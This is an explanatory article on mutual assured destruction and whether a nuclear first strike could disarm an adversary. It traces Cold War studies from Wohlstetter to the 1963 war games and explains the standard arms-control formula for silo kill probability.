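# Mutual assured destruction and whether a nuclear first strike can disarm an adversary

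## What does mutual assured destruction claim about a first strike?

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers could absorb the heaviest nuclear attack the other can make and still destroy the attacker. The term comes from the Cold War, when American analysts applied it to the United States and the Soviet Union, and writers now use it for other pairs of nuclear powers. Whether a first strike could disarm a state depends on how many of its weapons would survive. MAD is only a name for the case in which enough would survive, though people often take it to show that no state could disarm another by attacking first.

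A first strike is a nuclear attack that one side makes before the other has used its own nuclear weapons. The attacker may target a few bases, cities, or the enemy's whole nuclear force. A disarming strike is a first strike that destroys so much of that force that the enemy cannot inflict unacceptable damage in return. A second strike is retaliation with whatever weapons remain, and survivability is a nuclear force's ability to withstand a first strike and remain usable. Counterforce attacks target the enemy's nuclear forces and their command system, while countervalue attacks target cities, population or industry.

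Destroying an adversary's nuclear weapons, known as counterforce, is much harder than destroying its cities. Leitenberg (2026) points out that large cities are essentially immobile, so the number of warheads needed to destroy them is easy to calculate and changes little. Weapons, however, can be moved, hidden or protected under concrete. A 1976 study aid for US Air Force students, abridged in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), accordingly ranks the capacity for a disarming strike as "far greater" than the capacity for a second strike. The attacker has to destroy nearly all of the victim's weapons, while the victim needs only a small number to survive and still be able to reach the attacker's cities.

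The United States and the Soviet Union both spread their long-range weapons over three kinds of launcher, called the triad. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) stood mostly in underground silos at known locations, protected by concrete and steel. Nuclear-powered submarines carried submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and relied on staying hidden. Bombers were vulnerable on the ground but could take off before an attack landed. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972), in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"*, give the usual argument for keeping all three, that an enemy facing only one kind of weapon could concentrate its resources on defeating it. They also report that some arms controllers thought the submarines were sufficient, and argued that vulnerable weapons such as bombers only gave the enemy a reason to strike before they could be used.

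### McNamara's criterion

Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Johnson, made "assured destruction" an official standard. In his January 1968 statement on defence policy, he described it as the ability to inflict "an unacceptable degree of damage" on any attacker, even after a surprise attack. His department had already specified that the United States should be able to destroy, in retaliation, 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry. According to Glaser and Fetter, in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), the United States calculated that this required 200 delivered warheads of one megaton each (the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT). Delivered warheads are those that explode on their targets after losses to the enemy's attack, malfunctions and any defences, so the stockpile has to be larger.

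These percentages did not come from a study of what Soviet leaders feared. Glaser and Fetter trace them largely to diminishing returns. The first warheads can go to the biggest cities, and each later one finds fewer people and factories to destroy. A speech that McNamara gave in September 1967, quoted in another article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives an idea of how quickly the curve flattens: 400 such weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. Twice the warheads, then, bought perhaps ten more points of population and no more industry than the criterion already demanded. (McNamara was rounding, and the two estimates may not share the same assumptions, so the comparison is rough.)

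William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's aides, told an interviewer in 1996 that assured destruction was "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he also thought of it as a white lie. In a June 1962 speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, McNamara had proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should aim chiefly at enemy forces and spare cities. The Air Force's Strategic Air Command then asked for some 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs, and McNamara kept asking Kaufmann where the ceiling was. Assured destruction provided one. Kaufmann's account is compatible with the story about diminishing returns. The flattening curve doesn't show how much damage deters, but a defense secretary could use it to justify where he stopped buying weapons.

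The generous threshold did not weaken McNamara's argument that damage limitation, meaning the reduction of harm from enemy retaliation, was out of reach against the Soviet Union. Glaser and Fetter observe that if the United States could not hold Soviet retaliation below even that high level of destruction, a stricter standard would have led to the same conclusion. The number has much weaker support as a measure of what deterrence requires. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that political leaders would recognise even one hydrogen bomb on one city as a catastrophic blunder. Harold Brown, a former Secretary of the Air Force, wrote in the same year that an attacker's idea of unacceptable damage would vary with what it stood to gain. Neither view implies a threshold of 200 warheads, and by later estimates, which counted fire as well as blast,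 fewer warheads would cause the same number of deaths.

### Brennan's acronym

Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute in New York, added "mutual" to "assured destruction" to ridicule the doctrine with the acronym MAD. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the term to a 1969 *New York Times* article, while some popular accounts date it to 1962. The earlier date seems unlikely because in mid-1962 McNamara was still recommending attacks on military forces, so Brennan would have had no such doctrine to mock. Williamson's *Mutually Assured Destruction* quotes the historian Roger Hermiston, who credits McNamara himself with the phrase in the early 1960s, but the quotation also wrongly calls McNamara Secretary of State. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*, written while Nixon was president, already named Brennan as the source.

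Brennan's writing from those years explains his objection to the doctrine more clearly than it shows where the phrase came from. In "The Case for Missile Defense", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1969, he proposed instead that after any plausible Soviet attack, the United States should be able to do at least as much damage to the Soviet Union as it had suffered or could still suffer. In the journal *Orbis* in 1971, he wrote that the country should not deliberately build a permanent system in which millions of innocent civilians would die if the system failed. He could tolerate it as an interim arrangement, so long as people looked for ways out. In a 1972 report that Brennan co-wrote, Boylan and colleagues reprint both passages and abbreviate the doctrine as "AD", not "MAD". So 1969 is the better-supported date for the phrase, but the evidence is a magazine's account from three decades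 later, not a dated text by Brennan that contains the words.

### A condition, a policy and a prediction

Brennan disliked mutual assured destruction as a policy. Other people use the term for a physical condition, or for a prediction about how states will behave, and much of the confusion about first strikes comes from switching between these meanings.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) can refer to a condition, a policy or a prediction. The University of Illinois' *nuclear policy terms*, a teaching glossary, describes the condition as one in which two adversaries have each deployed enough protected nuclear weapons to destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. Dictionary.com describes the policy, calling MAD "a U.S. doctrine of reciprocal deterrence". In his introduction to Sokolski's *Getting MAD* (2004), a collection of essays on the doctrine, Henry Rowen reduces the policy to two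 rules, which are to aim at people rather than the enemy's weapons and not to defend against those weapons. Rowen notes that people held each rule either because breaking it would be a bad idea or because breaking it was impossible, and that this caused some confusion. Senator Edward Brooke stated the prediction in 1970 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reproduced in Pry's *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the U.S., 1970-80* (2010). "Neither side could rationally attack the other", he said, because neither could prevent devastating retaliation.

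Each of the three can be true without the others. In Rowen's account, Soviet leaders rejected MAD as a policy because they never accepted that it was good to be vulnerable. But they built large protected forces, including mobile ICBMs, which helped bring about the condition. The condition can also hold while the prediction fails. Boylan and colleagues called deterrence a psychological phenomenon and worried about a leader who would accept heavy losses if he expected his own country to recover and the United States to disappear.

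Of the three, only the condition settles whether a disarming strike would work, and it does so by definition. The Illinois glossary includes the word "protected" in its definition. It is therefore circular to argue that American and Russian missiles are safe from a first strike because the two countries live under mutual assured destruction. To know that they live under it, we must first know that enough missiles would survive.

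Neither the prediction nor the policy of mutual assured destruction rescues the argument. The prediction that rational states will not attack may explain why nobody attempts a disarming strike, but it has no bearing on whether one would succeed. The policy of refraining from building accurate missiles and missile defences will make each side's forces safer if both sides follow it, but either government can abandon it. Brooke plainly understood that the stalemate did not guarantee itself, because his testimony urged a freeze on the testing and development of MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets) on the ground that they threatened the Soviet ability to retaliate.

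Albert Wohlstetter had raised the same doubt in 1959, before the acronym existed. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he asked whether deterrence necessarily followed once both sides could deliver nuclear weapons. He thought most people believed it did, and warned that the requirements were stringent. Later analysis of the period partly supports him. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn judged in *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (1972) that a first strike able to reduce Soviet retaliation to "tolerable" levels was still feasible for the United States in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when both countries already had the bomb.

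### How survivors change the incentive

A small model shows how the payoff of a first strike depends on the number of enemy warheads that survive it. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and every warhead that survives a first strike reaches its target. For the country deciding whether to strike, continued peace scores 0. Being struck first scores −100, the loss of the country as a functioning society. Striking first scores +10 if the enemy has no warheads left, the value of removing a rival. Each surviving warhead lowers the attacker's score by the same amount, until it reaches −100 at 200 survivors, McNamara's figure. Beyond that the score stays at −100, since little remains to be lost. The scores are invented, and only their order and the shape of the decline matter.

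With *n* survivors, up to 200, striking first is worth 10 − 110 × (*n*/200). If the leader believes there is a probability *p* that the other side is about to strike, waiting is worth −100*p*. Striking first becomes the better choice when *p* is high enough that waiting is worth less.

| Share of enemy force surviving | Warheads surviving | Score for striking first | Striking first is better if the perceived chance of being struck is |
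|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +10 | anything, even zero |
| 5% | 50 | −17.5 | above 17.5% |
| 10% | 100 | −45 | above 45% |
| 15% | 150 | −72.5 | above 72.5% |
| 20% or more | 200 or more | −100 | never |

If no warheads would survive a first strike, each country does best by attacking, even if it is certain that the other will not. Once about 18 warheads would survive, less than 2 percent of the force, an unprovoked attack does the attacker more harm than good. Fear of being attacked can still be a reason to strike first when many more would survive. At 100 surviving warheads, a leader who trusts the other side will wait, but one who thinks an attack more likely than not will strike, preferring a certain −45 to an expected loss of more than 50. Both sides waiting and both racing to strike first are then stable outcomes, and a false rumour could move them from waiting to racing. Rowen makes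 the same point without numbers in his introduction to Sokolski's volume, where he writes that the incentive to pre-empt grows when both sides have vulnerable forces.

The 20 percent in the last row depends on the assumed size of the arsenal. A country with 10,000 warheads would need only 2 percent of them to survive, and one with 250 would need 80 percent.

The model also assumes that losses stop mattering after 200 warheads, which is disputable. McNamara estimated in 1968 that certain wars of the mid-1970s might kill 120 million Americans without a significant missile defence, and between 10 and 40 million with defences costing $10 billion to $20 billion. Boylan and colleagues thought the gap between 10 million and 120 million deaths enormous. A leader who agrees, and is convinced that war is coming, still has a reason to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible before they are launched,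 even if the rest could wreck the country. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*, therefore usefully lists two American aims separately. Crisis stability meant that neither side could gain from a first strike, and mutual assured destruction meant that each had an adequate second strike. A country with a large enough arsenal can have an adequate second strike even though its adversary could still gain by striking first.

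### Ways to keep weapons usable

A state can raise the share of its weapons that survive by hardening them, hiding them or multiplying them. Hardening a silo forces the attacker to land a warhead very close. Hiding a submarine or a mobile missile leaves the attacker without an aim point. Adding weapons helps when they are separate targets, because the attacker then needs more warheads and more of them have to work. Putting extra warheads on an existing missile adds no target, although it increases what that missile can do if it survives. These protections also depend on the attacker's equipment. Better accuracy weakens hardening, better sensors weaken hiding, and MIRVs weaken the protection of numbers because one attacking missile can then threaten several silos.

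The fourth option is to fire before the warheads arrive. Launch on warning raises the share of weapons that a victim can use without making any of them harder to destroy. Retaliation then depends on radars, communications and the people who must decide, in minutes, whether an attack is real, rather than on hardened silos and submarines. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* describes how the prospect of losing its retaliatory force could tempt a state either to strike first or to launch on warning. If the warning is false, the state that launches has made the first strike.

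## When did a disarming strike stop being feasible?

For most of the 1950s, the United States could probably have destroyed the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear force in a first strike, but by the mid-1960s it no longer could. The common claim that mutual assured destruction has held "since the 1960s" is therefore about right, though the starting date varies by several years depending on how much retaliation one thinks a government would accept.

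### Wohlstetter and the bombers on the ground

In the early 1950s American deterrence relied on bombers, many of which were to fly from overseas bases close to the Soviet Union. Albert Wohlstetter led a study of those bases at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, and finished it in 1954. Bases near the target saved fuel, but they were also where the Soviet Union could most easily destroy the bombers. Wohlstetter's "The Delicate Balance of Terror", written in 1958 and published in 1959, estimated that the Soviets could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield to nearby bases as to targets at intercontinental range. It also estimated that Soviet missiles would be more than twice as accurate at the shorter range, and that the bases would get little warning. By then, according to RAND's text of the essay, the Air Force had brought many bombers home and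 used the overseas bases chiefly for refuelling.

This made the bombers much harder to destroy without adding any aircraft or bombs. Wohlstetter argued more broadly that owning bombs does not deter an enemy who can destroy them on the ground. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Soviets had ten thousand warheads and missiles, and the United States only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, Soviet aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the crater, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving such an attack.

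The United States also could not make itself safe simply by building more bases. A squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while an ICBM that could destroy it cost perhaps $16 million. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at about ten to one in the attacker's favour, which implies roughly three missiles for each squadron.

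He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. It must operate year after year in peacetime at a bearable cost, without dangerous accidents or false alarms.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. Its bombers or missiles must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission.
5. They must penetrate the enemy's fighters and defensive missiles.
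6. They must destroy their targets in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

Losses compound from one hurdle to the next. If four-fifths of the weapons survived the attack, and four-fifths of the remainder cleared each of four later hurdles, only about a third of the original force would complete its mission (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33).

Wohlstetter doubted that the missiles then in development would make retaliation easy. Minuteman, a small ICBM, could sit in dispersed shelters, and the submarines carrying the Polaris SLBM could hide. But an enemy might jam the long-distance radio links to the submarines or destroy the communication centres. Both missiles were also inaccurate and carried small warheads. He calculated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000, but that it would take about 60 if everyone had a shelter that could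 withstand 100 pounds per square inch (psi) of blast pressure. The missiles' inaccuracy and small warheads mattered only if the Soviet Union built blast shelters for whole cities. His warning about bombers was more immediate, and it turned out to apply best to the Soviet Union.

### The 1961 study of a limited first strike

American politicians worried in the late 1950s about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had only about 20 ICBM launch pads, according to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001). General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, doubted the figure when he met Kennedy that month and asked for U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union to resume. The two senior generals at the meeting, Lyman Lemnitzer and Maxwell Taylor, disagreed with him.

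The Soviet missiles were also slow to launch. Lemnitzer told Kennedy that an alert crew with a fuelled missile and warm equipment needed 5 to 10 minutes. An unfuelled missile needed 15 to 30 minutes, and a crew on routine standby with cold equipment could take three hours. None of these missiles was protected by a silo, since the Soviet Union put no ICBMs in silos until early 1964 (National Security Archive, 2018).

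The Berlin crisis made these facts more urgent. Khrushchev had demanded a settlement of the city's status by December, and NATO planned a series of ground operations if he cut off Western access. If those failed, the only large nuclear plan available was the Single Integrated Operational Plan for 1962 (SIOP-62). Planners expected its full force of 2,258 aircraft and missiles to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population. Carl Kaysen (1961), a Harvard economist on Bundy's White House staff, asked in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* whether a president would order such an attack after the Soviets had repulsed three divisions at the German border. He proposed that the military examine a much smaller first strike against Soviet long-range forces.

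Kaysen's sketch started with 88 aim points: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases they could use on the way to the United States, and two points at each of at most eight ICBM sites. Attacks on the staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 points to hit first. Of these, 21 were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers could hit all 62. If a quarter of the aircraft dropped out or crashed on the way, 55 would have to set out. They would fan out, fly in low under the Soviet radars, and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of one another. Kaysen ruled out using missiles for the opening attack because they were unreliable and hard to coordinate.

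Kaysen thought the plan had "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success". He estimated that the first wave might kill around 500,000 Soviets and would probably kill fewer than a million. But if the Soviets retaliated against American cities with only a few megatons, between 5 and 13 million Americans would die (3 to 7 percent of the population), because a few large weapons could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago. He assumed that each Soviet ICBM carried a seven-megaton warhead, so one or two missiles could deliver that much. He hoped the threat of further American attacks would persuade Khrushchev not to use any surviving weapons, but admitted that this was speculation.

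The sketch had two weaknesses that better flying could not fix. American planners could target only four of the eight possible missile sites. A 15-minute spread between the first and last bombs was also longer than an alert Soviet crew needed to launch a fuelled missile, so the plan worked only if the crews were not ready. Kaysen meant it for use after a serious defeat on the ground in Europe, when the crews probably would have been ready. He did acknowledge that the Soviets might also disperse their bombers or have missile submarines at sea.

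On 19 September Kennedy sent Power a list of questions through Taylor (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*). One was whether the existing plan was too rigid for a surprise first strike during a crisis over Berlin. The brief record of their meeting the next day contains no discussion of Kaysen's alternative. Lemnitzer defended SIOP-62 in October, which Burr takes as a tacit rejection of that alternative. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986*, Kaysen said he had worked on the idea with Henry Rowen and denied that they had ever urged anyone to carry it out.

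The study is good evidence that the United States could have destroyed most of the Soviet long-range force in 1961, but much weaker evidence that it could have escaped retaliation. A Pentagon study from December 1960 had already concluded that attacking Soviet forces was not a "high confidence" way to prevent unacceptable damage, even if the United States struck first. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Pentagon study, it projected that both countries would have retaliatory forces that neither could neutralise without a major technological breakthrough.

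### The build-up on both sides

American forces in 1961 had their own weakness. SIOP-62 counted on an alert force of 874 aircraft and missiles that could launch at once, but Kaysen warned that few, if any, might get away without sufficient warning. Keeping bombers in the air was too expensive to solve the problem for the whole force. In 1956 the average bomber had flown 31 hours a month, or about 4 percent of the time, and Wohlstetter pointed out that this included flights without bombs. The Air Force did keep a small number of armed B-52s aloft for much of the 1960s, as insurance against complete surprise. Minuteman and Polaris protected far more weapons. The change took about three years:

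| American weapons | SIOP-62 (1961–62) | May 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 79 | 558 |
| SLBMs | 80 | 208 |
| B-52 bombers | 447 | 630 |
| B-47 bombers | 760 | 450 |

The figures come from Kaysen and the National Security Archive, and the ICBM total for 1964 includes only the Minutemen that were on alert. The United States kept adding missiles until 1967, when it stopped at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs.

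These forces secured the American second strike but not the Soviet one, and Soviet planners could reasonably see them as a growing threat. In 1961, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* had listed striking back at Soviet bomber bases and missile sites first among the reasons for the forces McNamara recommended. The American advantage ended because the Soviet Union deployed more missiles and made them harder to destroy. It had a few hundred ICBMs in the mid-1960s and more than the United States by 1970. It began putting them in silos in 1964 and sent more missiles to sea, although the early silos were weak and the US Navy learned to follow many of the submarines.

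American missiles also became more accurate during the same years, but from a low base. The first Minuteman had a circular error probable (CEP, the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads fall) of 1.1 nautical miles. Minuteman II, available from late 1965, reduced this to between 0.26 and 0.34 nautical miles. That made it a much better weapon against silos, but by then there were many more silos to attack.

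### The war games of 1963

The best official record of the change comes from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret group that modelled nuclear wars for the president. In 1962 its members still found that the "net balance" after a war would favour the United States, whichever side struck first. A year later they compared wars beginning in each year from 1964 to 1968. Their figures for 1964, in the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963), were as follows:

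| Side that strikes first | Soviet weapons delivered on the United States | Megatons delivered | American deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 409 | 2,584 | 93 million |
| United States | 108 | 662 | 63 million |

By striking first, the United States would eliminate about three-quarters of the Soviet attack but prevent only about a third of the deaths. Part of the reason is that a few weapons can destroy the largest cities, where so many of the deaths would occur. The subcommittee also assumed that the Soviets would aim some of their weapons at American forces if they attacked first, but nearly all their remaining weapons at cities if they retaliated.

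The subcommittee assumed that both countries were already on high alert, which would help the Soviets get weapons away, so its result does not rule out a more successful surprise attack in peacetime. But it also favoured the attacker by assuming that American planners knew where at least 90 percent of Soviet ICBM launch sites were, and that the Soviets would not launch their missiles until a weapon had exploded on their territory.

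Its members then imagined a far stronger United States in 1968, with enough missiles to destroy 99 percent of the known unprotected Soviet missiles and 98 percent of the known hardened ones. They added air defences that stopped 95 percent of Soviet bombs and air-launched missiles, missile defences around 23 cities, and blast shelters for 34 million people. In this scenario, the Soviets still delivered 106 weapons and killed 51 million Americans. The largest share of the megatonnage came from ICBMs that the attackers had not located well enough to target, or that had survived the strike.

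General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, told Kennedy in September 1963 that the United States could not avoid unacceptable damage in a nuclear war, whatever it did. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate", according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent describes reaching a similar result by comparing costs. He spent most of a year studying weapons, defences, warning systems and shelters that might limit American losses, and found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack that cost less. The finding helped turn American policy towards protecting the country's own second strike.

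### Choosing a date

Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, argue that a disarming strike stopped being feasible in the mid-1960s. By then, they argue, there were too many targets and weapons were too inaccurate for either the United States or the Soviet Union to destroy the other's arsenal so thoroughly that it could not retaliate. They credit the United States with a potent disarming capability throughout the 1950s, and note that until 1956 the Soviet Union had no weapon with the range to reach the United States. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn asked only whether an American attack could have reduced retaliation to a "tolerable" level, and thought such an attack was feasible into the early 1960s.

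The evidence for a date as late as 1963 is weak. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 briefing to Kennedy and argued that some Air Force and CIA leaders expected a successful US first strike to become possible in late 1963. The National Security Archive disputes that reading because the study behind the briefing was an estimate of the consequences of war, not an American war plan. The study modelled a Soviet surprise attack and estimated that 48 to 71 million Americans would die.

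If the test is whether an American president could expect to avoid disaster by striking first, the declassified studies suggest that a disarming strike stopped being feasible in 1963 or 1964. The subcommittee projected that Soviet retaliation in 1964 would kill 63 million Americans, about a third of the population and more than McNamara's threshold of 20 to 25 percent. Kaysen's 1961 estimate of 3 to 7 percent was well below that threshold. But even Kaysen's plan was not safe by Bundy's later standard, under which one hydrogen bomb on one city would be a disaster.

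Soviet leaders seem to have felt secure later than American analysts thought they should. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) cites former officers who recalled that in the 1960s the military leadership considered retaliation after an American surprise attack nearly impossible, so some commanders wanted to be able to strike first. Political leaders insisted only later in the decade on harder silos and better warning and command systems so that the country could retaliate. The officers were interviewed decades afterwards and may have confused the dates, but their accounts are compatible with the American studies, because American planners had to worry about any Soviet missile that might survive even if Soviet planners could not be sure that enough would. In 1968 a Soviet Defence Ministry study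 found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first.

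## How is the chance of destroying a missile silo calculated?

The standard estimate of the chance that a warhead will destroy a missile silo uses four numbers: the warhead's yield, its accuracy, the silo's hardness and the share of missiles that work. Lynn Davis and Warner Schilling published the method in 1973, and analysts outside government still use it. The calculation can be done on a pocket calculator, but it is much harder to know how reliable the four numbers are and whether an estimate for one warhead still holds when hundreds arrive together.

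### The formula

The blast wave from a nuclear explosion weakens as it spreads. Each pairing of a warhead with a silo therefore has a lethal radius, the distance at which the blast pressure has dropped to the silo's hardness. The model treats this as a sharp edge, so that the blast destroys every silo inside the radius and none outside it. For silos harder than about 1,000 psi, a common version of the formula is:

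lethal radius in metres = 4,850 × (yield in megatons ÷ hardness in psi)^(1/3)

Because of the cube root, doubling the yield lengthens the radius by only 26 percent, and doubling the hardness shortens it by 21 percent.

The next step is the chance of landing inside that radius. Half the warheads fall within one CEP of the aim point, by definition. If the misses follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, then:

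kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

The chance of destroying the silo is 50 percent when the lethal radius equals the CEP, 94 percent when it is twice the CEP, and 16 percent when it is half the CEP.

The calculation so far assumes that the warhead works perfectly. Analysts account for missiles that fail to launch, break down in flight or carry a dud by multiplying the result by the missile's reliability. If the attacker sends several warheads, the silo survives only if all of them fail. With *n* warheads that each have an overall chance *p* of destroying the silo, the combined chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Two warheads with a 50 percent chance each therefore have a 75 percent chance of destroying the silo. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) describes the usual plan as two warheads from different missiles for each silo, so a single failed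 missile does not leave any silo untouched.

### A worked case

*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) compares an American Minuteman III missile of 1985 with the same missile today. In both cases, two 335-kiloton warheads attack a Russian silo that can withstand 3,000 psi. The formula gives a lethal radius of about 234 metres. The missile's CEP was 183 metres in 1985 and is now about 120 metres.

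| | CEP of 183 metres | CEP of 120 metres |
|---|---|---|
| One warhead that works | 68% | 93% |
| One warhead, 80% reliability | 54% | 74% |
| Two warheads, 80% reliability | 79% | 93% |
| Press's figure for two warheads | 79% | 96% |

Press does not give a reliability figure. If it is 80 percent, the formula reproduces the 1985 result but falls three points short of the modern figure of 96 percent. With that reliability, 96 percent is the most that two warheads could achieve, because there is a 4 percent chance that neither works (0.2 × 0.2). A reliability of 86 percent would produce the modern figure but raise the 1985 figure to 83 percent. A CEP of 90 metres would also fit the modern figure. Press elsewhere puts American missiles at 90 to 120 metres by 2010, so the 96 percent may be for a more accurate missile than the one he describes. He says the 96 percent leaves out the benefit of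 newer fuzes.

Other published figures contain arithmetic errors. Roberts (1978), a master's thesis for the US Air Force's Air University, found that some calculations used expected numbers of weapons incorrectly. Two warheads with 80 percent reliability amount to 1.6 working warheads on average, but using 1.6 as *n* overstates the chance of destroying the silo. For the 1985 missile, it gives 84 percent instead of 79, because it ignores the possibility that neither warhead works.

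### Why accuracy matters more than yield

Halving the CEP has the same effect as multiplying the yield by eight. The kill probability depends on the square of the ratio of the lethal radius to the CEP. Halving the CEP or doubling the lethal radius makes that square four times as large, but doubling the radius takes eight times the yield. For the 1985 Minuteman, which carried a 335-kiloton warhead, halving the CEP would have raised the kill probability as much as switching to a warhead of nearly 2.7 megatons.

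The same rule lets an attacker with better guidance use smaller warheads. Press counts two halvings of the CEP since 1985 and concludes that American missiles could now do the same job with about 1/64 of the yield. That seems too large a reduction, because his own figures show the CEP falling from 183 metres to about 60 metres, with the new fuzes counted as extra accuracy. This threefold improvement implies about 1/28 of the yield.

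To offset a halving of the attacker's CEP, a silo would have to be eight times as hard, so a 3,000 psi silo would have to withstand 24,000 psi. In 1985, Leitenberg doubted that even claims of 4,000 to 6,000 psi meant much. He argued that a silo exposed to 4,000 to 5,000 psi would probably be in the rim of the bomb crater, where the rock fractures and neither the silo nor the missile would survive. Extra hardening helps only if the warhead lands farther away than the attacker intended.

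Improving accuracy further makes little difference once nearly every working warhead lands inside the lethal radius. Most silos that survive then do so because the missiles sent against them failed. An attacker can compensate for these failures by sending more warheads or by launching replacements for missiles that visibly fail early in flight.

### Most of the silos or all of them

Even if an attack is very likely to destroy any one silo, there can still be a good chance that some missiles in a large force survive. Suppose a country has 200 silos and each one's fate is independent of the others.

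| Kill probability for each silo | Silos expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 42 | practically zero |
| 93.4% | 13 | about one in a million |
| 96% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.65% | 0.7 | 50% |

The last column shows the chance of destroying all 200 silos, which is the kill probability raised to the 200th power. In the third row, the attacker destroys 192 silos on average, an extraordinary military success, but has only about one chance in 3,500 of destroying them all. The gap between Press's 96 percent and the formula's 93.4 percent also looks less trivial here, because it means a difference of about five surviving missiles.

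The attacker could send more warheads. With the modern missile and 80 percent reliability, a third warhead for each silo cuts the expected number of survivors from 13 to about 3, and a fourth cuts it to about 1. Sending four warheads to each of 200 silos takes 800 warheads and still leaves a 59 percent chance that at least one silo survives. A fifth warhead per silo lowers that chance to 20 percent. These figures assume that the extra warheads don't interfere with one another, which is doubtful.

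Whether eight surviving missiles would deter an attack depends on what they carry and how much damage the attacker would accept. With one warhead each, they fall far short of McNamara's 200 delivered megatons but far exceed Bundy's single bomb on a single city. With ten each, they could deliver 80 warheads. A planner who hopes only to limit damage may therefore accept a result that would be unacceptable to one who hopes to escape retaliation altogether.

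Eight is also only an average, and chance alone would usually put the number of survivors between 3 and 13. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* gives similar ranges for simulated Russian attacks on the American silo force. The smallest attack left 205 missiles and the largest left 102, each give or take 9. The simulations favoured the attacker by assuming that every Russian missile worked and that no warhead interfered with another. But a spread of 9 is roughly what chance would produce among 400 independent silos if the kill probability were known exactly. It therefore includes almost none of the uncertainty a real attacker would have about the kill probability itself, which would be large.

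### Errors that many warheads share

The formula assumes that each warhead's error is independent of the others. In a large attack, independent errors mostly average out, much as 2,000 rolls of a die will produce close to the expected number of sixes. But some errors affect many warheads at once. If a map places a whole missile field 20 metres too far south, every warhead aimed at the field will tend to land too far south by the same distance. Missiles launched from neighbouring silos may also share an error in their model of the Earth's gravity, and warheads falling on the same area pass through the same winds.

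Analysts call the distance between the target and the centre of the warheads' scatter the bias. Strictly speaking, CEP measures only how tightly the warheads cluster, so a missile can have an excellent CEP and still consistently hit the wrong place. Bunn and Tsipis calculated how bias would affect a Soviet attack on American silos that could withstand 2,000 psi. They assumed 550-kiloton warheads with a lethal radius of roughly 300 metres and a CEP of about 250 metres. A bias of less than 100 metres made little difference. At 75 percent reliability, a bias of about 280 metres reduced the share of silos destroyed by two warheads each from 72 to 50 percent. They pointed out that random errors tend to average out over an attack with 2,000 warheads, but an error shared by all the warheads does not.

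Peacetime tests cannot rule out a large bias, because missiles do not fly their wartime routes. The United States fires its test missiles from California to Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll with unusually calm weather. Most Soviet tests covered about 6,500 kilometres, but many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000. According to Leitenberg, neither country had tested a missile over the North Pole as of 1985. He cites the physicist Richard Garwin, who said that each new missile and each slight change of range produced a slightly different bias, which nobody had managed to calculate in advance. In some American tests of the early 1970s, the bias was larger than the CEP. James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, told the Senate in 1974 that accuracy might worsen by 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres) in real use. An error of that size would have made most warheads like the one in Bunn and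 Tsipis's example miss, because their lethal radius is only roughly 300 metres. It would have mattered much less for a warhead of many megatons, which has a far larger lethal radius.

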